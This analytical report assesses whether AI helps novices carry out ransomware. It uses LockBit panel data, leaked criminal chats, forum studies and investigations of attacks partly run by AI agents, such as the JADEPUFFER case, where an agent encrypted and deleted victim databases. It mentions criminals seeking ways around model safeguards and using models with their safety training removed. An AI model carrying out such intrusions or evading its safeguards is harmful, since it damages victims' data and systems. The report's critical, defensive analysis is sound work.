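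Data from LockBit's panel comes closest to giving a success rate, because it includes people who signed up and earned nothing. Affiliates used the panel to generate "builds", which are copies of the ransomware prepared for particular victims. In *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, Gray, Manatova and colleagues followed the 75 accounts from registration to payment.

Britain's National Crime Agency had earlier taken similar figures from LockBit's own systems. Its *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, published in May 2024, reports that 39 of the 119 affiliates who had negotiated with victims up to that February appear never to have received a ransom.

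| Stage | Up to February 2024 | December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 194 | 75 |
| Created a build | 148 (76% of accounts) | 54 (72% of accounts) |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 (80% of those with builds) | 35 (65% of those with builds) |
| Received a ransom | 80 (67% of negotiators) | 10 (29% of negotiators) |
| Received a ransom, as a share of all accounts | 41% | 13% |

Two of the 75 accounts belonged to the administrator and a tester, so ten out of 73 affiliates, or 13.7%, is slightly more accurate. (The paper gives this fraction as 4.1%, an arithmetic error.) The paper's headline comparison is also misleading because it uses two different measures. The 54% success rate before the police operation is the share of affiliates with builds who received a ransom, while the 11.5% rate afterwards is the number of paying victims divided by 156 successful builds. Using the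 share of affiliates for both periods gives 54% and 18.5%, a roughly threefold fall instead of the reported 4.7-fold one.

Of the 65 accounts that received no money in the later period, 21 never created a ransomware build, 19 created one but never negotiated, and 25 negotiated but were not paid. Only the second group's records look much like failed intrusions. The first group may have had no victim to attack, since creating a build mostly meant filling in a form. The third group had already got the ransomware onto a victim's computers, though some may have bought the access.

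*Inside LockBit* reports that 62 of the 75 accounts carried the label "newbie". Only 13 accounts did not, so at least 22 of the 35 negotiators must have been "newbies". The label may only mean that someone was new to the panel, so these figures may not show that beginners could reach negotiations. BaleyBeach, a "newbie" who attacked two American financial institutions, had come from another ransomware service, RansomHub, and brought an unfinished negotiation with him.

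An inactive account is just as hard to interpret. Trellix's *Inside the LockBit's Admin Panel Leak* describes an affiliate called GuillaumeAtkinson, who tried to negotiate with a Swedish company in January 2025. The LockBit data contain no conversation with that company, but its name appeared on RansomHub's site a few weeks later. He seems to have worked for both services, so inactivity on one would be weak evidence about his ability.

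Other affiliates may have earned money that the panel didn't record. Forescout found two negotiations that appear to have moved off the panel, perhaps so that the affiliate could avoid paying LockBit its 20% share. Some accounts belonged to security researchers, and Trellix had to exclude the builds they made to test the panel. Administrators had also suspended many accounts.

Some affiliates ran out of time. The record covers just over four months, while the police figures draw on about twenty months. Among builds that reached a victim, the average delay before the victim appeared in the database was 12 days, and the longest was 99. Someone who registered in April could have been competent and still had no victim in the database by the end of the month.

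### Was skill what held these groups back?

*From Lamborghinis to Ladas* argues that LockBit had a shortage of talent because 72% of users created builds, which takes little skill, but only 13.2% compromised a victim, which takes a lot. However, the 13.2% is a share of 1,183 builds, not of users. Affiliates often made several builds for one victim, and Forescout counts only about 550 real targets. Among the people who created builds, 65% reached a negotiation.

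The largest fall between the two periods was at the last stage, where the share of negotiators who got paid dropped from 67% to 29%. The later rate is uncertain because it covers only 35 negotiators, but its 95% confidence interval, 16% to 45%, is well below the earlier figure. By then the police had exposed and sanctioned LockBit's administrator. Victims might reasonably have doubted that the group could restore their files, and one victim's negotiator told Iofikdis that LockBit's tools often failed. He was trying to lower the price, but he expected the argument to work.

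A rough calculation suggests that getting victims to pay was probably a bigger obstacle for affiliates than getting into victims' networks. If everyone who created a build had reached a negotiation, and the same 29% had then been paid, about 15 affiliates would have received a ransom instead of ten. If the original 35 negotiators had been paid at the earlier rate of 67%, about 24 would have. The first estimate assumes that the extra negotiators would have done as well as the others, which if anything overstates the benefit of greater skill.

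Counting attacks instead of people weakens that conclusion. The National Crime Agency says that affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024 and drew at least 2,110 victims into negotiation, or about 30%. The later panel had 118 confirmed victims, which is 10% of its builds or about 21% of its targets. Both rates are below 30%, so affiliates seem to have become worse at the earlier stages too, whichever denominator is closer to the one the police used.

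The police operation may have caused that. The agency says the remaining attackers were less sophisticated, and LockBit began admitting anyone who paid $777, while earlier affiliates had paid thousands. If experienced people left because they no longer felt safe, law enforcement reduced the group's skill without making any individual less skilled. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. The agency also has an interest in presenting its operation as a success.

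Differences between affiliates working in the same months are better evidence that skill mattered, because everyone had the same damaged brand and much the same software. According to Trellix, Christopher got 8 of his 14 victims to pay, while JamesCraig got 1 of 11 to pay. All five accounts labelled "verified" received a ransom, compared with five of the other 68 affiliates. The administrators may have given affiliates that label because they were already bringing in money, so the label doesn't prove that the administrators could spot talent in advance.

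Christopher's advantage may have had little to do with computers. He mostly demanded modest sums from companies of similar size and was willing to discount them heavily. Only 17% of Swan's victims paid, but one company paid him about $2 million, far more than Christopher earned. That payment made up 86% of all the ransoms traced to the panel, and the other 17 averaged roughly $21,000. It takes judgement to choose a victim who can pay and to know how much to ask for.

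Trouble with trust or the police explains the decline of whole groups better than a lack of skill does. Conti broke up after its leaders took a political side and its chats leaked, Black Basta broke up after quarrels and fear of arrest, and LockBit shrank after a police operation. Each had made a great deal of money despite its technical failures. But these groups had already found enough capable people to become large, which made a lack of skill less likely to finish them. A novice working alone has no partners to quarrel with, has not yet attracted police attention, and may never get far enough for those problems to matter.

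Payment is also a poor measure of harm. The 25 recent LockBit affiliates who negotiated but earned nothing had still attacked their victims. An AI agent that helped more people get as far as negotiating could do considerable damage even if the victims refused to pay.

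## Reading what operators said about using AI

Conti's leaked chats end in early March 2022, almost nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Published studies of the chats report no use of AI, so the chats mainly show how a ransomware group worked without it. Black Basta's chats begin in September 2023, when anyone could use a chatbot. The Gentlemen's chats begin in November 2025, when AI could also write whole programs from a plain description.

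*Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Black Basta members discussed using ChatGPT for phishing (sending deceptive emails to get into a network), fixing faulty software, and checking stolen email addresses. It compares these uses to the mundane jobs that software developers and project managers give to AI. It doesn't report how often members used ChatGPT or how well it worked.

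The Gentlemen mention more purposes for AI, even though their leak is much smaller. That probably reflects a real increase, but no analyst of either group's chats gives a count of messages about AI. Analysts were also more likely to look for mentions of AI by 2026, when Check Point Research and Ransom-ISAC each gave it its own section.

### What The Gentlemen used AI for

| Purpose | Person | Evidence |
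|---|---|---|
| Building a control panel | zeta88 | His own statement |
| Looking up technical facts | zeta88 and affiliates | His advice to colleagues, and a screenshot of an AI answer |
| Writing to victims | zeta88 | His remark that AI would write the text |
| Making the group's logo | Unknown | Data in the image file that names ChatGPT |
| Help during a break-in | Wick | His complaint that it wasn't working |
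| Sorting stolen data | Protagor | A proposal |

The best evidence is for the least important use, the logo. Most of the rest comes from what members told one another.

According to Check Point Research, zeta88 told affiliates to ask AI how a common firewall works instead of asking in the channel. Here AI takes over some of the question-answering a senior colleague would do. The manufacturer's documentation probably covered the same facts, though, so a search engine might have worked nearly as well. Zeta88, who had plenty of other work, may have benefited most. We would learn more from knowing whether the affiliates came back with the same question.

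On 14 March 2026, while attacking a network of more than 600 machines, Wick complained that nothing worked and that the AI was giving him useless advice. Ransom-ISAC takes this as a sign that some members got much less out of AI than others. Wick was an active intruder, so he could probably describe his problem. But the quoted complaint doesn't identify the model or the question, and a human expert might have been stuck too. This was one failure, in the kind of unfamiliar situation where a junior at Conti would have asked an experienced colleague.

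zeta88 remarked that GPT and Claude could play the negotiator and write the text. Ransom-ISAC infers from his casual tone that this was already normal practice, though tone is weak evidence of that. It also concludes that AI lets Russian speakers negotiate in fluent English without a native speaker. Members also used an ordinary translation website, so AI was improving on help they already had. An affiliate who writes fluent English still needs to know how much a victim can afford, which seems to have mattered a great deal in LockBit's negotiations.

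In February 2026 zeta88 shared a list of Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, several of which he favoured for coding and technical questions. In April, qbit recommended a version of Qwen with its safety training removed. Ransom-ISAC sees a shift towards models that criminals run on their own machines, which leave no record with an AI company. However, recommending a model is weak evidence of using it. *GOLD SHERWOOD*, a profile of the group by the security company Sophos, refers only to "potential use of AI", particularly DeepSeek, and says it is unclear exactly how the group might be using it.

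Analysts also disagree about whether operators used AI to write code. Ransom-ISAC says the chats show AI being used exclusively for language, data review and negotiation support. "Exclusively" is too strong, because Check Point Research and KELA both report that zeta88 used AI to write a control panel. Their reports are compatible with Ransom-ISAC's narrower finding that the chats contain no AI-written malware and no AI-driven movement through a victim's network, since a control panel is neither.

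### Whether the group sorted stolen data with AI

Ransomware crews often steal far more data than they can read. A model that picked out the most damaging documents could strengthen their demands, so it matters whether The Gentlemen had got one to work.

In April 2026, Protagor suggested renting a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI models, to analyse stolen data. Ransom-ISAC states in its overview timeline that the group had rented one, but its detailed log for 17 April records only that Protagor wanted to, and its chapter on AI calls the idea a proposal. KELA also describes it as a suggestion, meant for hundreds of gigabytes of files. Check Point Research quotes Protagor admitting that he had "no idea how to do that", though he thought it was possible.

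The timeline entry is therefore almost certainly a careless summary, and the available chats show only a proposal. They don't rule out a later attempt, because the main channels went quiet on 22 April, the leak ends on 30 April, and several channels are missing.

Protagor could break into companies but admitted he didn't know how to set up a model to read what he stole, so using AI in this way had a skill barrier of its own. Someone else in the group, or a chatbot, might have helped him overcome it.

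Another group, FulcrumSec, appears to have gone further. RUSI cites a GuidePoint Security report that the group, which mainly steals data and threatens to publish it, used a language model to find material for pressuring a victim during a negotiation. RUSI also points to Leak Bazaar, a criminal marketplace that opened in March 2026 to make money from data stolen in ransomware attacks. Both developments could increase the harm from each break-in, but they don't help someone who can't break in unless he can buy the stolen data and use it to extort the victim.

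### The three-day panel

In the chats, zeta88 said that he used AI to build the admin panel for the group's ransomware in three days. He added that AI speeds up the work, but you still have to understand what you are doing, and guide and correct the code. Check Point Research and KELA both report this, but they rely on zeta88's word.

A panel of this kind is largely ordinary business software. It keeps records and lets affiliates create copies of the ransomware, and legitimate programmers often build similar systems. AI models have been trained on many examples, so this is a favourable case for them.

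To work out how much AI sped him up, we would need to know how long the same job would have taken him without it:

*speed-up = time without AI / time with AI*

The times with and without AI should both include fixing faults. If zeta88 would have needed 15 days without AI, finishing in three means he worked five times as fast. If he would have needed only four, because he had built similar panels before or could reuse old code, he worked a third faster. If he spent another nine days fixing faults after the first three, he was only 1.25 times as fast as the 15-day estimate. The published accounts don't show which of these is closest.

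Ransom-ISAC's log shows zeta88 starting work on an "ops panel" on 3 January 2026 and finishing it on 14 January. If this was the same panel, it took him 11 days, though he may have worked on it part-time or had a rough version after three days. But the group had been recruiting affiliates since September 2025 and may have had more than one panel.

People also tend to misjudge how much AI helps them. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* cites an experiment with early-2025 tools in which software developers expected AI to make them faster but took 19% longer with it. Models have improved much since then, and zeta88 was reporting how long the work took rather than how fast it felt. His figure is plausible, and it is good evidence that a capable developer could build a useful criminal tool quickly with the AI available by early 2026, but it is weak evidence of how much of that speed came from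 AI.

The panel doesn't show how much AI would help novices. If 60 novices in 100 could finish such a panel with AI, compared with 10 in 100 using the best other help, the uplift would be 50 percentage points. If only 5 could finish it with AI and 4 without, the uplift would be one point. An expert might take three days in either case. The operator's caveat about correcting the code suggests that a novice would struggle, but he wasn't a novice and, as far as the accounts show, hadn't watched one try.

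Most ransomware beginners don't need to build a panel, because they get one when they join a service as affiliates. AI coding matters more to someone who wants to start a service. For zeta88, who ran most of The Gentlemen's operation himself, finishing a panel quickly would have left more time for attacks, recruitment and negotiation. AI may therefore reduce the number of skilled people a group needs without reducing the skill its leader needs.

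### Three years of forum discussions

Beginners are easier to find on open criminal forums than in a ransomware group's private chats. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which first appeared in March 2026, uses CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts. A search for words connected with AI found 97,895 threads that began between 1 November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 10 December 2025.

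Software sorted these into topics so that the researchers could follow changes over time. They then read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 of these at random across forums and dates and 300 from across the topics, and a language model selected the other 2,603 as being about AI coding. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The language model also labelled 106 threads, about 0.1% of the total, as cases of someone using AI to overcome a barrier. This count is unusable because, when the researchers checked, the model had put almost every thread in the wrong category, although about 80% of the threads it selected were relevant.

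The researchers concluded from this reading that AI coding mostly helps people who already have skill, while beginners get more from ready-made scripts. Experienced users had AI write routine code or explain errors, much as they had used search engines and programmers' help sites before. They said users had to know what to ask for and how to spot mistakes. Many of the success stories came from people's legitimate jobs and hobbies.

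The researchers also looked for tools, guides or services that successful users might be selling. They found few, and almost no discussion of AI changing or expanding ransomware work. They believed real gains would have produced a visible market, as earlier innovations did. This argument is reasonable for methods that people profit from sharing, but weaker for a ransomware affiliate, who earns more by keeping a good method to himself. The forums in the archive are open to anyone, so a private group like The Gentlemen could use AI every day without appearing in the data.

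The result is also hard to apply to ransomware. The researchers argue that technical skill matters only marginally in the crimes they studied, because people can copy or buy most of what they need. If they are right, there was little skill barrier for AI to lower. Much of the forum material concerns spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams, whereas a ransomware affiliate has to find his way through an unfamiliar company's network. A script is less often enough for that work, so finding that AI gave little help to scammers who already had scripts doesn't show that it would give little help to would-be intruders.

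From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around mainstream models' safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. They turned to models they could run themselves, which they found slower and less capable. The researchers conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to discourage large-scale use by beginners. The Gentlemen's interest in Chinese and unrestricted models suggests that more determined criminals look for alternatives.

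A later version of the paper extends the data to 10 July 2026, by which time the collection had grown to 175,290 threads. It grew by about 11,000 threads a month after the original cut-off, up from about 2,600 before, though some of that growth could come from changes in what the archive collected. From January 2026, members widely took up AI coding, especially with Claude, much as legitimate programmers did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results, and the researchers did not change their conclusion.

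This follow-up matters most here because it covers much better models, but its sample is smaller and more lopsided. The researchers read 575 threads, 548 of which the language model had selected. They had warned that such a selection, taken alone, would give a "wholly misleading" picture because it favours long discussions of AI coding. It could easily exaggerate how many people use AI to code. It is less clear that it would hide successful beginners, although people often don't mention their success.

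Some members announced that they had finished a piece of software with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. If many of them were beginners, AI did remove the coding barrier, at least to their own satisfaction, but they then faced a commercial one.

### Offenders' doubts about AI

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, used a narrower sample that includes more of the criminal elite. Their database, from Flare, the security company that employs Paquette, covers both invitation-only and beginners' forums. They searched it for discussions of AI and its malicious uses between 1 January and 31 July 2025, and kept 163 of the 12,707 threads they found. These contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. They excluded threads about sexual images and automated cryptocurrency investment, along with bare lists of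 AI tools.

They rated each thread for technical knowledge of AI. About 40% were rated low, 28% medium and 32% high. The ratings apply to whole threads, in which an expert may be talking to a beginner, so they can't show which people benefited.

The study applies a standard theory of how innovations spread, in which a person hears about an innovation, forms an opinion of it, decides whether to adopt it, uses it, and then confirms or reverses the decision. Dupont and colleagues judge that in the first half of 2025 offenders were still at a stage of "experimental curiosity", with real expertise confined to a small core. Offenders saw more promise in using AI for fraud than for writing malware. Some were discussing AI agents that would negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised, but this doesn't show that they were close to using them.

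Offenders' most common doubt was that people exaggerated what AI could do, since its code was often poor and it couldn't handle complex tasks. They also worried that AI companies monitored conversations and would cooperate with the police. Products made for criminals were no safer, because a seller might be collecting his customers' stolen data. Members mentioned 27 such products in the threads, 21 of them only once or twice, and experienced members dismissed several as scams or as ordinary chatbots with their restrictions removed.

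A novice may not be able to tell a useful product in this market from a fake. Mainstream models largely avoid that problem. ChatGPT was the most frequently mentioned legal product, appearing in 32 of the 61 threads that discussed legal products.

Dupont and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their sample. They used AI tools for the initial search, which may have missed slang. Some contributors were probably undercover security analysts, and offenders may have kept their best methods to themselves. The study measures what people were willing to say about AI, not how many used it.

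Experienced criminals also have a motive for insisting that skill still matters, because their reputation and income depend on it. When zeta88 says that you still need to understand the code, he is also praising his own skill. One contributor to the study wrote that good malware still needed advanced knowledge, then admitted that he was probably trying to protect his job. A user of a French-language forum said AI saved a lot of time for someone with his experience, but feared what it might do for a beginner who barely knew how to code. The CrimeBB researchers interpret some of the talk about expertise as an attempt to preserve its status in hacker culture.

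Beginners who admit failure have no such motive, and the 2026 forum follow-up found many of them complaining. But none of these sources followed a group of beginners to see how many succeeded, or compared them with similar people who didn't use AI.

### RUSI's argument about business models

RUSI gives an economic reason to expect slow change. It argues that ransomware criminals innovate when their income falls, rather than whenever new technology appears. Ransomware grew in the late 2010s with software much like the banking malware that had existed for nearly a decade, but the business had changed. Criminals began to attack organisations instead of individuals, divided the work among specialists, and collected payment in cryptocurrency. They also built brands that victims would recognise and trust to restore their files.

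RUSI thinks a group that is making money has little reason to risk replacing its methods with AI. It also thinks that getting into networks doesn't limit ransomware, since so many organisations are poorly protected. When the Cl0p group stole data relating to more than a thousand victims at once, it seems to have had trouble managing them all. RUSI therefore expects AI to have its first large effects on how criminals exploit stolen data.

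The argument fits the established groups well. Black Basta used ChatGPT for small tasks but otherwise worked much as before, and LockBit's affiliates seem to have lost more income to victims who refused to pay than to failed break-ins. But a large supply of weak targets doesn't mean everyone can attack them. Conti kept advertising for experienced intruders, and The Gentlemen paid outsiders for access.

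RUSI's reasoning also applies poorly to people who aren't yet ransomware criminals. Someone who has never managed an attack has no profitable routine to protect, so he loses little by trying AI. Newcomers could adopt AI quickly even if successful groups adopt it slowly, and a skill barrier mainly affects newcomers.

### Which models the records predate

| Record | Ends | Too early for |
|---|---|---|
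| Conti's chats | March 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Black Basta's chats | September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 and Claude 4 |
| Forum threads read by Dupont and colleagues | July 2025 | GPT-5 |
| CrimeBB, original sample | December 2025 | The surge in AI coding with Claude in early 2026 |
| The Gentlemen's chats | April 2026 | GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 |
| CrimeBB, follow-up | July 2026 | GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 |

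Failures in these records go out of date faster than successes. If zeta88 could build a panel in three days with the models of early 2026, a similar developer can presumably do so with later ones. Wick got useless advice, but a model released six months later might have given good advice. The forum beginners who couldn't repair their code might also succeed with newer models, particularly if an AI agent can now run the program, find the fault and fix it without them.

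The CrimeBB follow-up is a reason not to assume that better models will automatically help beginners. It covers about six months of forum discussion, during which AI coding improved a lot. The researchers saw many more people using AI but did not see beginners catch up. Most of the discussion was about writing software rather than breaking into networks.

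## Comparing the chats with attacks that used AI agents

By the second half of 2026, security companies were describing attacks in which an AI agent did some of the work inside a victim's network. Investigators reconstruct these attacks from commands and files on the computers involved, so they can see what happened but usually can't tell who gave the orders or what that person knew. The leaked chats, by contrast, show people talking but seldom the attack itself.

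To compare the chats with attacks that used AI agents, a reader needs to know what the person and the agent each contributed to an attack, how skilled the person was and whether the attack achieved its purpose. Investigators often infer the answers, and some are much better supported than others.

### JADEPUFFER and the missing key

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the cloud security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack run by an AI agent, which took place in late June 2026. Sysdig named the operator JADEPUFFER, and the operator has no known link to an established ransomware group. The attack began on a server with a known flaw. The agent searched that server for passwords and other secrets, then attacked a second server that ran the victim's live databases. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then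 deleted whole databases.

Clark says that the model drove the attack from end to end, but he also explains in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person chose the victim, set up the operation and provided the servers behind it. The agent also already had an administrator's password when it reached the second server. Sysdig never saw the agent find that password and calls its origin unknown, while CyberScoop infers that a person got it from an earlier break-in. If so, the operator supplied much the same thing as an access broker sells, and The Gentlemen paid outsiders for similar access.

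The evidence that a model did the rest is good. The agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of code in a short time, and the code was full of plain-language explanations that people rarely bother to write for something they will use once. When one login failed, the agent sent a correction 31 seconds later that fixed the specific cause. It also acted on text planted on a target, which an ordinary scanning program would not have understood. (The planted text suggests that researchers had set up the first server as a decoy.)

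Other details are less certain. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from programmers' documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address works and has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, and Clark can't rule out that the operator controls it. CyberScoop reports evidence that the attack used several models, and mentions that the agent accessed keys for four AI companies' services. The keys alone would be weak evidence that the attack used several models, because the agent was collecting any secrets it could find.

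The attack seems to have failed as extortion. The agent generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, but according to Clark it never saved the key or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. According to a comment in the agent's code, the databases had already been backed up to another server before the agent deleted them, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. Black Basta also had trouble restoring victims' files, but its members had a working business that these failures could damage.

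The agent was best at fixing faults it could notice immediately, such as a failed login or a database that was still there after a command to delete it. Losing a key causes no immediate problem, and an extortionist discovers the mistake only when a victim pays and wants the data back. Someone who has handled a few ransoms would know to check beforehand.

### How skilled was the operator?

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thinks the operator was unskilled (quoted in Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). Walton points out that the operator let the model encrypt a system without making sure anyone kept the key, and didn't provide their own Bitcoin address. He also complains that people now use the name JADEPUFFER for the agent and forget the person directing it.

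Walton may be right, but both of his reasons are open to doubt. Sysdig doesn't resolve the question of the address. The key that the agent displayed may have survived in the agent's records, where Sysdig couldn't see it, since the agent must have read the results of its commands to correct them. Even if the key was lost, the mistake was in code that the agent wrote, so a competent intruder who trusted the agent too much could have had the same result as a beginner who didn't know what to check.

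The operator soon returned with better software. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a July attack on the same entry server, with the same contact address in the ransom note. A copycat would have little reason to reuse that address, because victims willing to pay would be writing to whoever controlled it, not to the copycat. The new ransomware protects its keys in the standard way, so whoever holds the matching private key can restore the files. It also targets trained AI models, which Clark estimates would cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild.

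An amateur could have bought this program or asked an AI model to write it, but the improvement makes it less likely that the operator had no idea how extortion works. Sysdig had published an explanation of the first program's mistake on 1 July, and the operator may have read it, much as The Gentlemen read Black Basta's chats. Or the new program may already have been in development.

In the July attack, the agent failed to download the ransomware, apparently because it requested a slightly wrong file name. It then wrote and revised a series of scripts in under six minutes to run the ransomware on the underlying machine. Clark treats this as a sign that the agent can adapt, but the scripts relied on a copy of the file that seems never to have arrived. An experienced colleague would probably have checked the file name first.

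Clark goes too far in concluding from the June attack that the skill needed to run ransomware has fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent". The operator supplied a victim, servers and probably a password, and the agent still botched the part that was meant to bring in money. Criminals were evidently able to hold exposed databases to ransom on a large scale before anyone used an agent. Clark mentions older extortion campaigns against the same type of database, in which the same contact addresses recur across thousands of victims. JADEPUFFER's agent adapted to a less predictable series of obstacles, and that may be real uplift, but the attack doesn't show how much more the operator could do with AI than without it.

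The June attack looks more serious if harm is measured by data destroyed rather than ransom paid. The victim lost its data whether or not the operator understood ransomware, and a less competent extortionist may leave a victim worse off than a professional would.

### The attacks on schools

In September 2026, an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware service broke into a school in the UK and used it to reach other schools. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) presents this as the first case investigated by the security company Bitdefender in which some of the activity looked like a person at a keyboard and some looked like a model making repeated attempts, each based on the result of the last.

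Bitdefender distinguished human activity from an AI agent's mainly by timing. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, altered one part of it after another 49 seconds, and replaced it with a completely different one 47 seconds after that. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite than for a small correction, but across nine retries the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds, however large the change. Earlier that day, before the retries began, simpler commands had arrived two to sixteen minutes apart, which fits a person reading the results and deciding what to do next.

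Nine retries is a small sample, and a person with several versions prepared in advance could paste in a new one just as quickly. But other signs point to a model. The scripts carried labels and revision numbers, and one request to the school's backup software contradicted the manufacturer's documentation in a way that suggested it was written from memory. That error also shows the agent getting something wrong that a person could have looked up.

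Bitdefender couldn't examine the attacker's machine, so it doesn't know which model the attacker used or whether a person was copying commands and results back and forth by hand. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, summarises the likely arrangement as a person choosing objectives while an agent did the repetitive work and dealt with failures. The timing supports that summary fairly well, but a ten-minute pause could mean careful thought or confusion, so the timing can't show whether the person chose objectives from experience or asked a chatbot what to do next.

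This arrangement resembles a Conti attack team, in which a junior carried out steps that a more experienced colleague had chosen. In the 3AM case, the agent seems to have done the junior's work and some of the troubleshooting that a junior would have passed to that colleague. It did well at joining the schools' separate networks, a fiddly job in which one wrong detail stops everything and an error message often indicates what to fix. The affiliate didn't need AI to write the ransomware, because the service supplied it.

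The attack succeeded as a break-in, since it spread from one school to others. It is good evidence that an agent can now do part of an intruder's job, but it shows almost nothing about whether a novice could have run the attack. Belonging to a ransomware service doesn't show that an attacker is skilled either, because by the end LockBit was admitting anyone who paid $777.

An AI company could better judge an attacker's skill if the attacker used its model and the company kept the conversation. Someone who gives precise technical orders looks very different from someone who asks how to make money from a list of passwords. But an attacker who runs a model on their own computer leaves the company no such record.

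### Faster and cheaper, but not new

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in November 2026, covers a much larger set of incidents. The attackers used software that others had built for authorised security testing. Its AI agents search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to these tools being widely available and working with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

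The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited, and said ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. It also said the tools gave attackers no capabilities beyond those of a typical attacker. Yet it said they contributed to "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale.

These statements are consistent if they refer to a typical attacker, who already knows how to do most of this and can now do more of it. They don't show how much the tools help a beginner, who could gain a great deal even from a tool that gives a competent intruder no new abilities.

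*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for later use. Getting a foothold is an important part of a ransomware attack, but the attacker still has to turn it into a payment or sell it to someone who can.

In early November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that software companies were finding. Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Incidents may have increased in between, or the agency may have learned of them late. Existing attackers may also have switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, which would increase AI-assisted attacks without a similar increase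 in the total and without any new attackers.

The tools are noisy, so defenders can easily detect them. Obvious AI attacks are therefore probably overrepresented in what agencies see, compared with attacks by a careful person who uses a chatbot for help.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned on 5 December of largely automated campaigns against organisations worldwide since at least October. In the title, "super intelligence" means ordinary AI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order requires the term. She adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

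The FBI tells defenders to look for behaviour such as very fast decisions and quick changes to failed requests. It also lists internet addresses that attackers have used and traces that one tool leaves in file names. These signs can help defenders identify an agent, but they don't show how skilled the person who started it is. The FBI had also warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the tools, and state hackers are not novices.

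People still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises a report by The Hacker News. It also cites a count of 8,427 control panels for one of these tools that were visible on the internet. Of these, 7,596 (about 90%) first appeared after the tool was removed from its public download page on 8 October. Some panels belong to researchers and security testers, so this isn't a count of attackers. It still shows that removing a program achieves little once people have copies, as with the leaked ransomware code.

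Cheap attempts can lower a skill barrier even if each attempt is no better than before. If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

*P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a beginner with an agent has only a 1% chance of breaking into any one organisation, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 63%, even if the beginner's skill doesn't improve. Real attempts are less independent, because an agent that can't deal with a common defence will fail wherever it meets one. The calculation also assumes a large supply of weakly protected targets, which RUSI and the British agency both think exists.

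So besides letting existing criminals do more, "faster and cheaper" attacks could also bring in newcomers, provided they can use the access they eventually get. None of these warnings includes an estimate of how often that has happened.

### What the 84% and 80% figures count

The CBS News headline linked AI to 84% of ransomware attacks, but the article reports that criminals exploited AI in attacks experienced by 84% of surveyed *victims*. The article cites the 2026 Ransomware Risk Report, which is probably the latest edition of an annual study of IT and security professionals by Semperis, a security company.

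Victims and attacks are different units because one organisation can suffer several attacks. In an invented survey, each victim has had three attacks, and criminals used AI in 46% of all attacks, independently each time. The share of victims with at least one AI-assisted attack would be:

*1 − 0.54³ ≈ 84%*

The headline figure could therefore be much higher than the share of attacks, depending on how the survey worded its question and how often the victims were attacked.

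It is also unclear how the victims knew that attackers had used AI. Specialists at Sysdig and Bitdefender compared code and timing to the second and were still unsure about important details. A manager answering a survey may have reasonably inferred AI use from unusually fluent phishing emails, but a fluent criminal could also have written them. And 44% of respondents said that attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems, which is different from attackers using AI to do something they otherwise couldn't.

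In a survey from July 2026, Proofpoint asked the more useful question of whether AI had made an attack more effective. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* reports that 65% of organisations that had suffered an attack said it had. They credited AI with more convincing phishing and impersonation, and with better theft of passwords. These answers are opinions, since victims can't observe how the attack would have gone without AI. Even if every respondent was right, most ransomware crews could already deceive people or buy stolen passwords.

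The earlier claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks has weaker support. It comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a paper by researchers from MIT's Sloan business school and the company Safe Security. According to Gooding's *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, critics including the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the paper relabelled traditional ransomware operations as AI-enabled without evidence. They also pointed out that Safe Security sells AI-based products for managing cyber risk.

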